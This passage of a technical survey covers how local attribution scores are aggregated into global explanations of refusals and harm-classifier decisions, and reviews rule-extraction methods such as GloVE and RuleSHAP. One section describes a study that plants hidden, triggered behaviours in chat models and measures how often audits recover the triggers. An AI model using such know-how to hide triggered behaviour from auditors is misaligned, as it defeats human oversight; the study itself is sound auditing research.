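Here $p_{cj}$ is the share of word $j$'s importance that comes from texts the model assigned to class $c$. The entropy $H_j$ rises as the importance is spread more evenly across classes, so a word keeps most of its importance if it matters for only one class and loses most of it if it matters equally for all of them.

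The team tested the formulas on two neural networks. One, built with a dataset of 3,000 review sentences, classified each sentence as positive or negative with 0.85 accuracy. The other sorted posts from a collection of about 20,000 into 20 topics with about 0.75 accuracy. They calculated LIME scores for a separate set of test texts and used each formula to combine the scores into a global ranking of words. They then removed words from every text in the order of that ranking, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per post, and measured how much the probability of the model's original classification fell. If a ranking is good, the first few removals should cause a large drop.

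Removing words in the order ranked by LIME's own formula worked only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first words removed mattered no more than random ones. Both alternatives did better on both tasks. The simple average did slightly better than the homogeneity-weighted formula on reviews, but worse on topics, where the gap was larger. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the simple average did worse on topics because a word can be very important for one topic and unimportant for the other 19, which lowers its average.

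The results show that the choice of formula can determine whether a global ranking is informative at all. However, the test favours formulas that ignore frequency, because it removes only words that are present in a text and so measures how much a word matters when it occurs. A developer who wants to reduce the total number of refusals needs to account for frequency. Both models were also small classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about chat models.

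The homogeneity-weighted formula would be a bad choice for concept C. Suppose the model refuses the 100 prompts in which C scores +0.30 and answers the 100 in which it scores −0.30. Each outcome then contributes half of C's importance, so the entropy is at its maximum and C's weighted importance is zero.

### Problems that no average repairs

A better summary can recover concept C because the individual scores contain its effects. Other problems are in the scores themselves, so averaging them differently doesn't help.

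One such problem is that concepts interact. Suppose a prompt names a person and asks where they are, and a model always refuses it. The table shows three invented models that would refuse this prompt. All three answer if the prompt contains neither concept.

| What causes refusal | Refusal with name only | Refusal with location only | Refusal with both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
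| Both concepts together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models, and so are their averages over thousands of similar prompts. But removing the person's name would end refusals in the first model, have no effect in the second, and halve refusals in the third.

A concept's average score also depends on how often it appears with correlated concepts. If either "kill" or "murder" is enough for a 90% chance of refusal, "kill" scores 0.45 in a prompt with both words and 0.90 in a prompt without "murder". Researchers can treat synonyms as one concept, but this doesn't work for concepts with different meanings, such as a medical topic and the profession of the people who usually ask about it.

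To separate correlated concepts, a method has to test prompts that contain one without the other, and people may never write such prompts. Suppose that at a help desk for programmers, 98% of the prompts with "kill" resemble the earlier "process" prompt and 2% resemble the "neighbour" prompt. The average Shapley value of "kill" is 0.98 × 0.35 + 0.02 × 0.775, or about 0.36, even though the model refuses only about 12% of these prompts. The score is high mainly because the model refuses 60% of the time when the prompt contains "kill" but not "process", a version that hardly anyone at the help desk would send. The negative score for "process" balances the total, but someone who reads only a list of refusal triggers would see "kill" with an apparent effect of 36 percentage points.

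LIME has the same weakness. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, notes that altered inputs may not represent the model's behaviour near the original input. The resulting explanation may then be of little use for understanding the original case.

#### Disagreement between methods

For the same help desk, the average score of "kill" is 0.12 with leave-one-out attribution, 0.28 with LIME and 0.36 with Shapley values. The scores differ only because the methods weight the altered prompts differently.

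When methods disagree in this way, a developer with a specific question can still choose between them. One who wants to know what would happen if users left out "kill" should use the leave-one-out figure, because it measures the effect of removing the word. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is too pessimistic about such cases. It argues that this kind of disagreement makes it virtually impossible to choose a method, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with.

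Vascotto and colleagues propose averaging explanations instead. They trained three kinds of model on the same tabular data, explained each with a suitable method and averaged the scores. Scores with opposite signs partly cancel, which they consider desirable because it penalises disagreement. In a list of triggers, though, a concept on which the explanations disagree strongly can look like one with no effect. The three explanations also describe different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between them.

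#### Unstable scores

Local explanations can also change between runs because methods such as LIME randomly sample altered inputs. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same inputs. With the same classifier, LIME consistently selected relevant words such as "crypto" for one newsgroup post but selected uninformative words for another.

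The team also created artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The data had six regions, and in each one, three of eight features determined the label. LIME often selected the features that defined the boundaries between regions instead of the ones that mattered inside the region it was explaining. In one region, it found the right features after the team reduced the spread of the altered inputs to a tenth of the default.

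Averaging over many prompts reduces random variation in the signed mean and the conditional mean, but it doesn't correct an error that all the explanations share. If the altered inputs are too spread out, LIME may select the same few features in every explanation. The global summary would then look very consistent because of how LIME was set up. Agreement between local explanations is therefore weak evidence for a trigger unless it persists when researchers change such settings.

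### What an attribution can't reveal

More computing power doesn't solve all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that common attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output for a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the example.

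The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the example, and some baseline inputs have values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The proof also extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values.
2. The range of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest near the example, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this assumption.

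Under these assumptions, any attribution score can occur with any model behaviour near the example, so a user can't determine the behaviour from the score alone. In the worst case, any test based on the score has a specificity of at most 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than random guessing.

An example shows what this rules out. Suppose a feature measures how threatening a prompt sounds, from 0 to 10. The prompt has a value of 5, and the two baseline prompts have values of 2 and 8. The table gives the probability of refusal for three possible models.

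| Behaviour near 5 | At 2 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 8 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rises with threat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Refusal doesn't change | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Refusal falls with threat | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

With only one feature, completeness determines the score, which is 0.5 minus the baseline average of 0.2, or +0.3, for all three models. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether slightly gentler wording would make refusal less likely, make it more likely or have no effect.

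The theorem is narrower than its title might suggest. It doesn't directly apply to a concept that is simply present or absent. If a prompt has one such concept and the baseline is the prompt without it, a complete score is exactly the effect of removing the concept. Problems return with two concepts, as the name-and-location example shows, but that example doesn't depend on the theorem. The theorem also concerns the worst case among all possible models, and trained models might be easier to explain.

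Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if small changes to a feature mattered, or which direction to change it in. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. The experiments show that the problem occurs in practice, but they did not include text or language models, so they don't show how common it is for refusals.

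The team recommends defining the question exactly and then querying the model many times. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ as one feature moves over a distance $\delta$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. With $n$ random queries, the probability of detecting such a change is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

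For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries detect the change about 92% of the time. The number of queries grows quickly when several features can change together, and the team estimates about 20,000 for ten features. The formula assumes that the model's output is not random, so measuring refusal rates would require more responses. Matched edits apply the same basic idea to concepts in prompts.

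### Whether global explanations are harder to compute

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that explaining a model's behaviour on every input is harder than explaining one decision for some models and kinds of explanation, but not for others. They study classifiers whose inputs are lists of yes-or-no features. Unlike an average score, the explanations they consider must hold without exception.

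A sufficient reason is an explanation made up of a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. A local sufficient reason does this for one input, and a global one does it for every input. Suppose a classifier refuses exactly when a prompt mentions both killing and a person. If a prompt mentions neither, the absence of killing is enough to guarantee an answer, and so is the absence of a person, so this prompt has two minimal local sufficient reasons. The minimal global sufficient reason contains both features and no others, because determining the decision for every prompt requires knowing both.

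The example illustrates a general result. One input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. This makes the global search easier for some models. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
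| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows manageably with the number of features. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are harder still. For neural networks, the global explanation is therefore easier to find than the local one, but finding it can still be impractical.

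The global explanation also isn't very useful for a language model, because it must include every feature that can change the decision for at least one input. Most content words can probably change the response to some prompt, so the explanation would contain much of the dictionary.

Bassan and colleagues also analyse a problem closer to measuring refusal rates, which is to fix some features and count the share of all possible inputs that keep the same decision. For neural networks, exact counting is equally hard locally and globally, and probably harder than all the problems in the table. Researchers can still estimate a concept's average effect without exact counting, by testing a random sample and reporting a margin of error.

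### Better ways to summarise the scores

Reporting the distribution of scores reveals effects that cancel out and effects that are strong but rare. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared the mean absolute score, the default summary in the SHAP software, with three alternatives: the full range of a feature's scores, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and how often the feature was among the three most important.

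The choice of summary changed the rankings substantially. In a model that predicts income from census data, capital gains ranked third by mean absolute score but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute score (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gains) but were among the top three for 34%. Ranking features by their full range moved capital losses from eighth place to second, because a few people had extreme values.

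In the 1,000-prompt example, B and C both have a full range of 0.60, compared with 0.05 for A. The range between the percentiles is still 0.60 for C, but it falls to zero for B because B occurs in only 1% of prompts. A summary that excludes outliers can therefore exclude a rare trigger too.

Okeson and colleagues showed the four rankings to seven developers, who became less certain that they understood the models. This was the intended result, since their initial confidence came from a single ranking. Some used the differences to look for errors in the data, and one found patients with implausibly low blood pressure. The developers also worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings. The study was small, but it suggests that people use the extra information when they have it.

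A distribution can show that C has opposite effects, but not when each occurs. To find that out, researchers need to split the prompts into groups in which C's effect is consistent. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) describes a method for building a tree of explanations. At the bottom, each example has its own explanation, as in LIME. Higher up, a penalty pulls similar explanations together until a single one covers the whole dataset. The levels in between give one explanation per group. The method keeps checking the explanations against the model's outputs as it merges them, rather than just averaging finished LIME scores.

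Splitting prompts by their scores can create false groups. Suppose a concept has no effect, but its scores contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Separating the positive scores from the negative ones would give two groups with means of about +0.08 and −0.08. Researchers should therefore define groups by a feature of the prompts, such as topic, and check the effect on new prompts. Each group also needs enough prompts. If researchers divide C's 200 prompts into ten equal groups, each group's estimate comes from 20 prompts, and its standard error is about three times that of the estimate from all 200.

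Interactions require scores for pairs of concepts. The interaction between concepts $a$ and $b$ is

$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the probability of refusal with only those concepts present. This is the effect of the pair beyond the sum of the separate effects. In the name-and-location example, it is +1 if refusal requires both concepts, −1 if either is enough and 0 if each adds half. Pair scores therefore distinguish three models that individual Shapley values can't.

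Pair scores also describe "kill" better. On its own, the word raises the probability of refusal by 0.6. Its interaction is −0.5 with "process" and +0.35 with "neighbour". These figures explain why the model usually answers the prompt with "process" and refuses the one with "neighbour". An average score for "kill" would only reflect the mix of prompts.

The mathematical case for scoring groups is fairly strong. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a proof that individual attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. But the number of prompt versions needed grows quickly. A prompt with ten concepts has 45 pairs, so removing each concept and each pair requires 56 versions, including the original. Pair scores also miss effects that depend on three or more concepts, and they still require prompts that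 contain one concept of a pair without the other.

When removing a concept would make a prompt unrealistic, researchers can make a narrower claim. For the help desk, they could claim that replacing "kill" with "stop" in questions about processes lowers the refusal rate by a certain amount. People might ask either version, and because the claim specifies the comparison, it doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method. It doesn't cover questions about video games or murder.

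Narrower explanations can be more accurate, but they leave more cases unexplained. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) presents a method that lets users control this trade-off. Each local explanation applies only to inputs within a certain distance of its example. The user sets a maximum number of explanations and a minimum fidelity, or agreement with the model, and the method selects the combination that covers the most data. In tests on medical data with more than two classes, the selected explanations agreed with the model 90% of the time and covered 40–50% of cases. Existing global methods covered every case but agreed with the model only 70% of the time.

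These figures don't show that the narrower explanations were better on the cases they covered, because a global method with 70% fidelity overall might also reach 90% on the easier half of the data and 50% on the rest. A fair comparison would measure both methods on the same cases.

The cases an explanation leaves out may be the most important ones for safety. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, an explanation could cover half of all prompts with perfect fidelity and still miss every harmful answer. Researchers who narrow a claim should therefore report refusal and unsafe-response rates separately for the prompts it covers and the prompts it doesn't.

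## Turning many local explanations into rules

A claim about "kill" is more accurate when limited to questions about processes, and a rule can state such a limit. An average score gives a word one number for all prompts, whereas a rule can add a condition ("refuse if the prompt contains 'kill' and names a person") or an exception ("unless the person is a character in a game"). Rules can also distinguish the three models in the name-and-location example, which had identical Shapley values. One follows the rule "refuse if the prompt has a name and a location", and another follows the same rule with "or" instead of "and". The third, in which each concept adds half, fits a simple rule less well because its refusal rate rises gradually.

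Researchers can also test rules on new prompts by measuring their fidelity, which is how well they predict the model's decisions. Fidelity doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts in the rules.

*GLocalX* (2021) starts with decision rules that each explain one case and merges them step by step into more general ones. Prompts have no predefined features for such rules to use, so methods for text must first decide what the rules' conditions refer to.

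### GELPE: rules about words

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, use conditions about words. Their method, GELPE, explains a text classifier as follows:

1. A local explainer such as LIME scores the words in each text. GELPE reduces words to their dictionary forms so that "hates" and "hate" count together.
2. GELPE averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring words for each class, along with pairs of these words that occur close together.
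3. It converts each text into a list of yes-or-no answers about which of these words and pairs are present.
4. It trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels from the answers.
5. Each path through the tree becomes a rule.

The result is a small logic program in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule matched. This makes single rules hard to interpret. In a program for YouTube comments, the last rule labels a comment as spam only if the 31 rules before it didn't match.

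Agiollo and colleagues also compared seven local explainers and found that most of them disagreed, even on tasks as simple as recognising spam. GELPE uses one explainer at a time, so it produces seven different programs for the same classifier and doesn't resolve the disagreement. With 50 words per class, the programs for YouTube comments had fidelities from 43% (with SHAP) to 88% (with LIME).

The team suggests using fidelity to identify the more reliable explainers. Fidelity is a sensible way to choose words for one program, but it doesn't identify an explainer that is reliable in general. LIME gave the best programs for YouTube comments and some of the worst for text messages.

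Matching the classifier more closely can also require a much longer program. On tweets about the 2016 US election, a program of 16 rules with about four conditions each agreed with the classifier 70.5% of the time. One with 130 rules reached 76.6%, and one with 369 rules, averaging 18 conditions each, reached only 76.8%. Few people could follow the longest program. All of these programs imitate classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, so they are indirect evidence about chat models.

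### CLoVE: reasons for and against a label

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, October 2025) uses written concepts instead of words. It introduces the algorithms CLoVE, which explains single decisions, and GloVE, which combines those explanations into rules.

Both algorithms explain the decisions of harm classifiers, here Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, rather than a chatbot's unsafe answers. If a classifier flags "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", the algorithms' rules could explain why a product using that classifier blocks the question, but not what makes the product's chatbot produce harmful text.

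CLoVE would explain the decision to flag the Minecraft question in four steps:

1. A separate language model proposes concepts that support each possible label, such as a weapon-making request for "harmful" and a video game context for "harmless".
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the classifier towards each label.
3. A language model checks whether these words support each concept, and CLoVE discards the concepts that fail.
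4. CLoVE combines the remaining concepts into one explanation: harmful BECAUSE of a weapon-making request DESPITE the video game context.

A developer can use the DESPITE part to work out how to correct the classifier. Here the definition of harm is too broad, and the developer could amend it to exclude fictional settings.

The check in the third step is weaker than Gajcin and colleagues claim. They describe the verified concepts as "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but CLoVE only checks whether a concept fits a list of words. It doesn't remove the concept from the prompt and rerun the classifier. LIME does test the effect of deleting words, so there is some causal evidence about the word "weapon". But "weapon" fits the concepts "weapon-making request", "violence" and "military technology" about equally well, so the check can't determine which of these the classifier responds to,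 if any.

The check also seems lenient. In another example, the classifier wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The words that LIME scored as favouring "harmless" were "fish" and "cooking", but the final explanation includes "genuine inquiry", which neither word supports.

*GIFT*, a method for image classifiers, works in the opposite order. It first generates edited images that change the classifier's decision, and then a vision-language model describes the edits. The descriptions can still be wrong, but each one refers to a change that affected the decision. The equivalent for the Minecraft question would be to replace the weapon with a house, or the game with real life, and run the classifier on each version.

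### GloVE: from explanations to rules

GloVE turns a collection of CLoVE explanations into a graph, in which each concept is a node. It links two concepts if they appeared on opposite sides of the same explanation, so "weapon-making request" has a link to "video game context". GloVE then simplifies the graph in repeated rounds:

1. It groups similar concepts that support the same label, such as "weapon-making request" and "asks how to build a bomb".
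2. A language model proposes several names for the group.
3. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to entail each name, meaning that the name must apply if the concept does.
4. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts entail with a probability above a threshold. It merges those concepts under that name and keeps their links.

After the last round, each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful IF weapon request DESPITE video game context or educational purpose".

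The DESPITE part of such a rule is a condition, though it is easy to misread as an exception. The rule applies if a prompt contains the main concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts. A request for a weapon that mentions neither games nor education doesn't match the rule above, so GloVE needs another rule to classify it.

The entailment check prevents names that don't fit their concepts, but it favours broad ones. Almost every concept that supports "harmful" entails "asks about something dangerous", so that name would be chosen for most groups even though it explains very little. Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the links between concepts, but merging can still create false combinations. Suppose one explanation links weapons to video games and another links drugs to medical questions. If GloVE merges weapons and drugs into "dangerous request", the new rule also covers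 drugs in video games, which neither explanation mentioned.

### What the fidelity figures show

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on seven datasets and compared it with GELPE. The table gives the share of prompts on which each set of rules agreed with the classifier.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
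| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE did as well as GELPE on one dataset and better on the other six. For Llama Guard, it did better only on SafeRLHF, although accuracy overstates GELPE's performance on some of the other datasets. On XSTest, for example, GELPE's F1 score was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, so GELPE's rules identified almost none of the prompts that Llama Guard flagged.

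The highest fidelity figures are the least informative because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful requests. If a classifier flags 99% of these prompts, a rule that labels every prompt "harmful" has a fidelity of 0.99 but explains nothing. GELPE's results for Llama Guard fit this pattern. On both datasets, its rules agreed with the classifier 99% of the time and were one percentage point more accurate than the classifier, which is also what the constant rule would achieve if Llama Guard missed 1% of the prompts. GloVE's fidelity of 0.97 is therefore not evidence that its rules capture what Llama Guard does.

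BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest are a better test because they mix harmful and harmless content. GloVE's average fidelity on these four datasets is 0.78 for Granite Guardian and 0.65 for Llama Guard.

Always giving the same answer can also score well on mixed data. In an ablation study, the team removed GloVE's entailment check. For Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, the rules then had a fidelity of 0.73 but an F1 score of 0. This means they flagged none of the texts that Llama Guard labeled harmful. All their matches were on texts it labeled harmless, so always answering "harmless" would have matched at least 73% of its labels. The full version of GloVE had a fidelity of 0.56.

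The entailment check didn't consistently improve fidelity in the ablation. Without it, fidelity for Granite Guardian fell from 0.99 to 0 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm. On HarmBench it rose from 0.93 to 1, although the paper's text describes a fall on every dataset for this classifier. For Llama Guard, removing the check lowered fidelity on SafeRLHF from 0.77 to 0.32 and raised it on XSTest from 0.57 to 0.69. Swings between 0 and 1 on datasets of harmful requests suggest that the rules sometimes give the same answer to every request.

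Small differences between these figures mean little. For Llama Guard on HarmBench, GloVE's rules were reportedly five percentage points more accurate than the classifier but disagreed with it on only 3% of prompts. These figures can't both be true of the same prompts, so they probably come from different samples or runs.

The rules' robustness, which Gajcin and colleagues also present as a strength, made them a worse explanation of Granite Guardian, because an explanation should fail when the model it explains fails. The model and its rules were about equally accurate at detecting harm in the original OpenAIMod examples. Adding unrelated text around the examples lowered the model's accuracy by 29 points and raised the rules' accuracy by 4. Two sets of labels whose accuracies differ by about 32 points must disagree on at least 32% of texts, so the rules' fidelity on the altered texts was probably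 no higher than 68%.

#### A more informative comparison

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from classifiers for six two-label tasks, including toxicity. The rules' conditions concern the classifier's hidden states, and each is named after a vocabulary word associated with the state, so a condition called "worse" can hold for a text that doesn't contain the word. Always giving the more common label matched 50% to 57% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the task. Rules with a single condition matched 76.7% on average, and rules with 16 conditions matched 88.8%.

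The team also tested the rules on 281 texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly. This is a harder test than overall fidelity, because rules can agree with a classifier simply by being right when it is right. The rules reproduced 66.2% of the mistakes, compared with 50.9% for similar rules about the words in the text. When Gao and colleagues kept the same conditions but fitted their weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's, average fidelity was still 88.7%, and the rules reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes. Fitting the weights to the classifier's labels therefore added very little.

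### Whether people can use the rules

Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their own organisation and gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Each person then predicted how a classifier would label ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. With about 90 predictions per group, the standard error of the difference is at least seven percentage points, so only a very large benefit would have been detectable.

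The study also had no group without rules, so we can't tell whether either set of rules helped. People in the GloVE group rated their rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but the team tested several ratings, and one p-value this high could easily be due to chance.

The authors conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules and that there is a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. The rules' limited fidelity may have been part of the problem. GloVE's fidelity on XSTest was 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for Llama Guard, so even someone who applied the rules perfectly would have made many wrong predictions.

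A longer list of rules can have higher fidelity but be harder for readers to apply. Suppose a classifier has two labels. A short list of rules has a fidelity of 70%, and readers apply it correctly 95% of the time. A long list has a fidelity of 77%, but readers apply it correctly only 70% of the time. A reader's prediction is right if the rules are right and the reader applies them correctly, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel. Readers are therefore right 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% of the time with the short list and 0.77 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.30 = 61% of the time with the long one, so the short list gives them a better understanding of the classifier despite its lower fidelity.

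Researchers therefore need to measure what readers can do with an explanation. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a suitable standard, which requires explanations to help people do better on new examples than they would after learning on their own. For a harm classifier, one group could study labelled prompts and another the same prompts with the rules.

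### RuleSHAP: rules about scored properties

GELPE and GloVE explain classifiers, whereas *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) studies text that chat models write. It covers three behaviours that can contribute to misinformation: slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification. It doesn't measure refusals or harmful answers.

Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, works as follows:

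1. A model rates thousands of topics in climate action, health and gender equality from 1 to 5 on 11 properties. These are conceptual density, technical complication, commonality, social controversy, unambiguity, variation between places, variation over time, interdisciplinarity, positivity, negativity and neutrality.
2. The same model writes an explanation of each topic. Software measures the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the text, and a language model scores the three behaviours directly.
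3. For each of these measures, RuleSHAP calculates the Shapley value of every property for every topic. It combines them into one global weight per property, using the mean absolute value plus the standard deviation.
4. It trains boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Properties with larger global weights are more likely to appear in the trees. Each path through a tree becomes a candidate rule.
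5. A regression selects a limited number of candidates and ranks them by the size of their coefficients.

The regression finds the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\|v - Xw\|^2 + \alpha \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j + \varepsilon}$$

where $v$ contains the measured outcome for each topic, $X$ records which rules apply to which topics, and $\rho_j$ is the average global weight of the properties in rule $j$. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second reduces many coefficients to zero, as in HypotheSAEs, but with a heavier penalty for rules about unimportant properties. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

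RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, also extracts rules from boosted trees and selects them with a regression, but it doesn't use Shapley weights. Shapley weights help most when a trigger combines several properties. Suppose a tree path has five levels, each level uses one of the 11 properties at random, and the trigger depends on two of them. If all properties are equally likely to be chosen, both appear on the path about 12% of the time. If the Shapley weights raise the chance of each to 30% per level, both appear about 67% of the time.

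To compute Shapley values, RuleSHAP looks in the data for a similar topic with the required ratings instead of editing the prompt. Nobody can change how common a topic is while leaving everything else about it the same. The rules therefore describe associations between a topic's properties and how the model responds, and they may omit the property that causes the difference in responses.

#### The planted triggers

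Sovrano tested the method by planting behaviours with known triggers. A program checked each topic's ratings and added an instruction to the system prompt when the ratings met a condition. There were three sets of instructions:

- The simplest asked for a single sentence if the topic's commonality was 4 or less, and for several paragraphs otherwise.
- The next asked for several paragraphs if commonality was at most 2 and positivity was at least 3. If positivity was 4 or 5, it also asked for subjective, negative framing.
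- The most complex kept those instructions and also asked for convoluted language if interdisciplinarity was 1, 3 or 5. Such a trigger is called non-convex because the values that activate it have gaps between them.

Pairing each trigger with the measures it should affect gives 14 triggers, which Sovrano planted in five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If $G$ is the set of planted triggers and $r(g)$ is the rank of the first extracted rule that exactly matches trigger $g$, then

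$$\text{MRR@}k = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(g) \le k]}{r(g)}$$

A match in first place counts as 1, a match in second place as 1/2, and a match below place $k$ as 0. MRR@1 is therefore the share of triggers for which the top rule is an exact match, with the right outcome, properties and thresholds.

Averaged over the five models, RuleSHAP had an MRR@1 of 0.571, compared with 0.314 for RuleFit. Each model had 14 triggers, so RuleSHAP exactly matched 40 of the 70 and RuleFit matched 22. Single decision trees matched none. The table gives MRR@1 by trigger complexity. The SHAP column covers only the ranking of properties, because SHAP doesn't produce rules.

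| Trigger | Cases | SHAP ranking | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Combination of properties | 25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Non-convex | 30 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The improvement was largest for combinations, where the Shapley weights should help most. RuleSHAP's top rule still missed 18 of the 30 non-convex triggers.

RuleFit found the exact trigger much less often than RuleSHAp, but its top rules identified the affected topics almost as well. Sovrano measured the correlation between the topics covered by the top rule and those covered by the planted trigger, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleSHAP is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs to know the exact condition, rather than just which prompts are affected.

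RuleSHAP produced 7,757 rules in total, 12.4% fewer than RuleFit but still far too many to read. Its ranking helps when one rule stands out. Among the rules for the length of GPT-4o's explanations under the most complex instructions, the top rule correctly identified uncommon, positive topics, and its coefficient was about 18 times that of the next rule.

The benchmark is easier than finding a natural trigger. The trigger conditions used the same ratings that Sovrano gave to RuleSHAP, so the right properties were always among the 11 candidates. A researcher looking for refusal triggers would have to guess the relevant properties. The 14 triggers also come from only three sets of instructions, and several share the same condition but have different outcomes.

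Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP without planted behaviours and used the results to change a model's responses. One rule identified 173 topics on which Llama-3.1 8B tended to write subjectively. Asking for an objective tone on those topics lowered the average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that the rule can be used to select topics for an intervention. It doesn't show that the properties in the rule caused the subjective writing, because the same request would probably make explanations of other topics more objective too. Sovrano calls the extracted rules "audit hypotheses" and recommends testing them with targeted changes to the input.

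In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) connect rules to neurons whose removal disrupts the behaviour, which requires access to the model's internals. They found these neurons more reliably when they split the data by a nearly faithful rule, so an accurate rule can also help researchers find the mechanism behind the behaviour.

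### Choosing a ranking, a rule list or a written policy

A ranking is the best choice when researchers have many candidate concepts and can test only a few, because it can show which to test first without describing every interaction. A list of weights can also be a good final explanation if the concepts' effects are roughly additive. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart use a readable regression of this kind to explain which responses people and automated judges prefer.

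A rule list is better when a concept's effect depends on the rest of the prompt, as it does with "kill", or when an auditor needs predictions that anyone can reproduce. The list should be short enough to read and have clearly higher fidelity than the best constant answer. Researchers should also report how many prompts each rule covers, because a rule that matches only three prompts can be perfectly accurate by chance.

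A written policy such as "Flag requests for weapons unless they concern a video game" is easier to discuss and revise than 130 rules about words. But readers may disagree about whether a prompt concerns a video game, so the policy's fidelity can be measured only as applied by a particular person or model.

Developers can also ask a model to state its own policy, but the answer needs the same testing as any other explanation. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) audits such statements. A judge model classifies a stated policy as absolute if it allows no exceptions, conditional if it lists some, and framing-sensitive if the response depends on wording. An absolute policy is the easiest to disprove, because one harmful answer contradicts it. The judge marks policies too vague to classify as "opaque", and these may be impossible to disprove.

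## Measuring a concept's effect with matched edits across prompts

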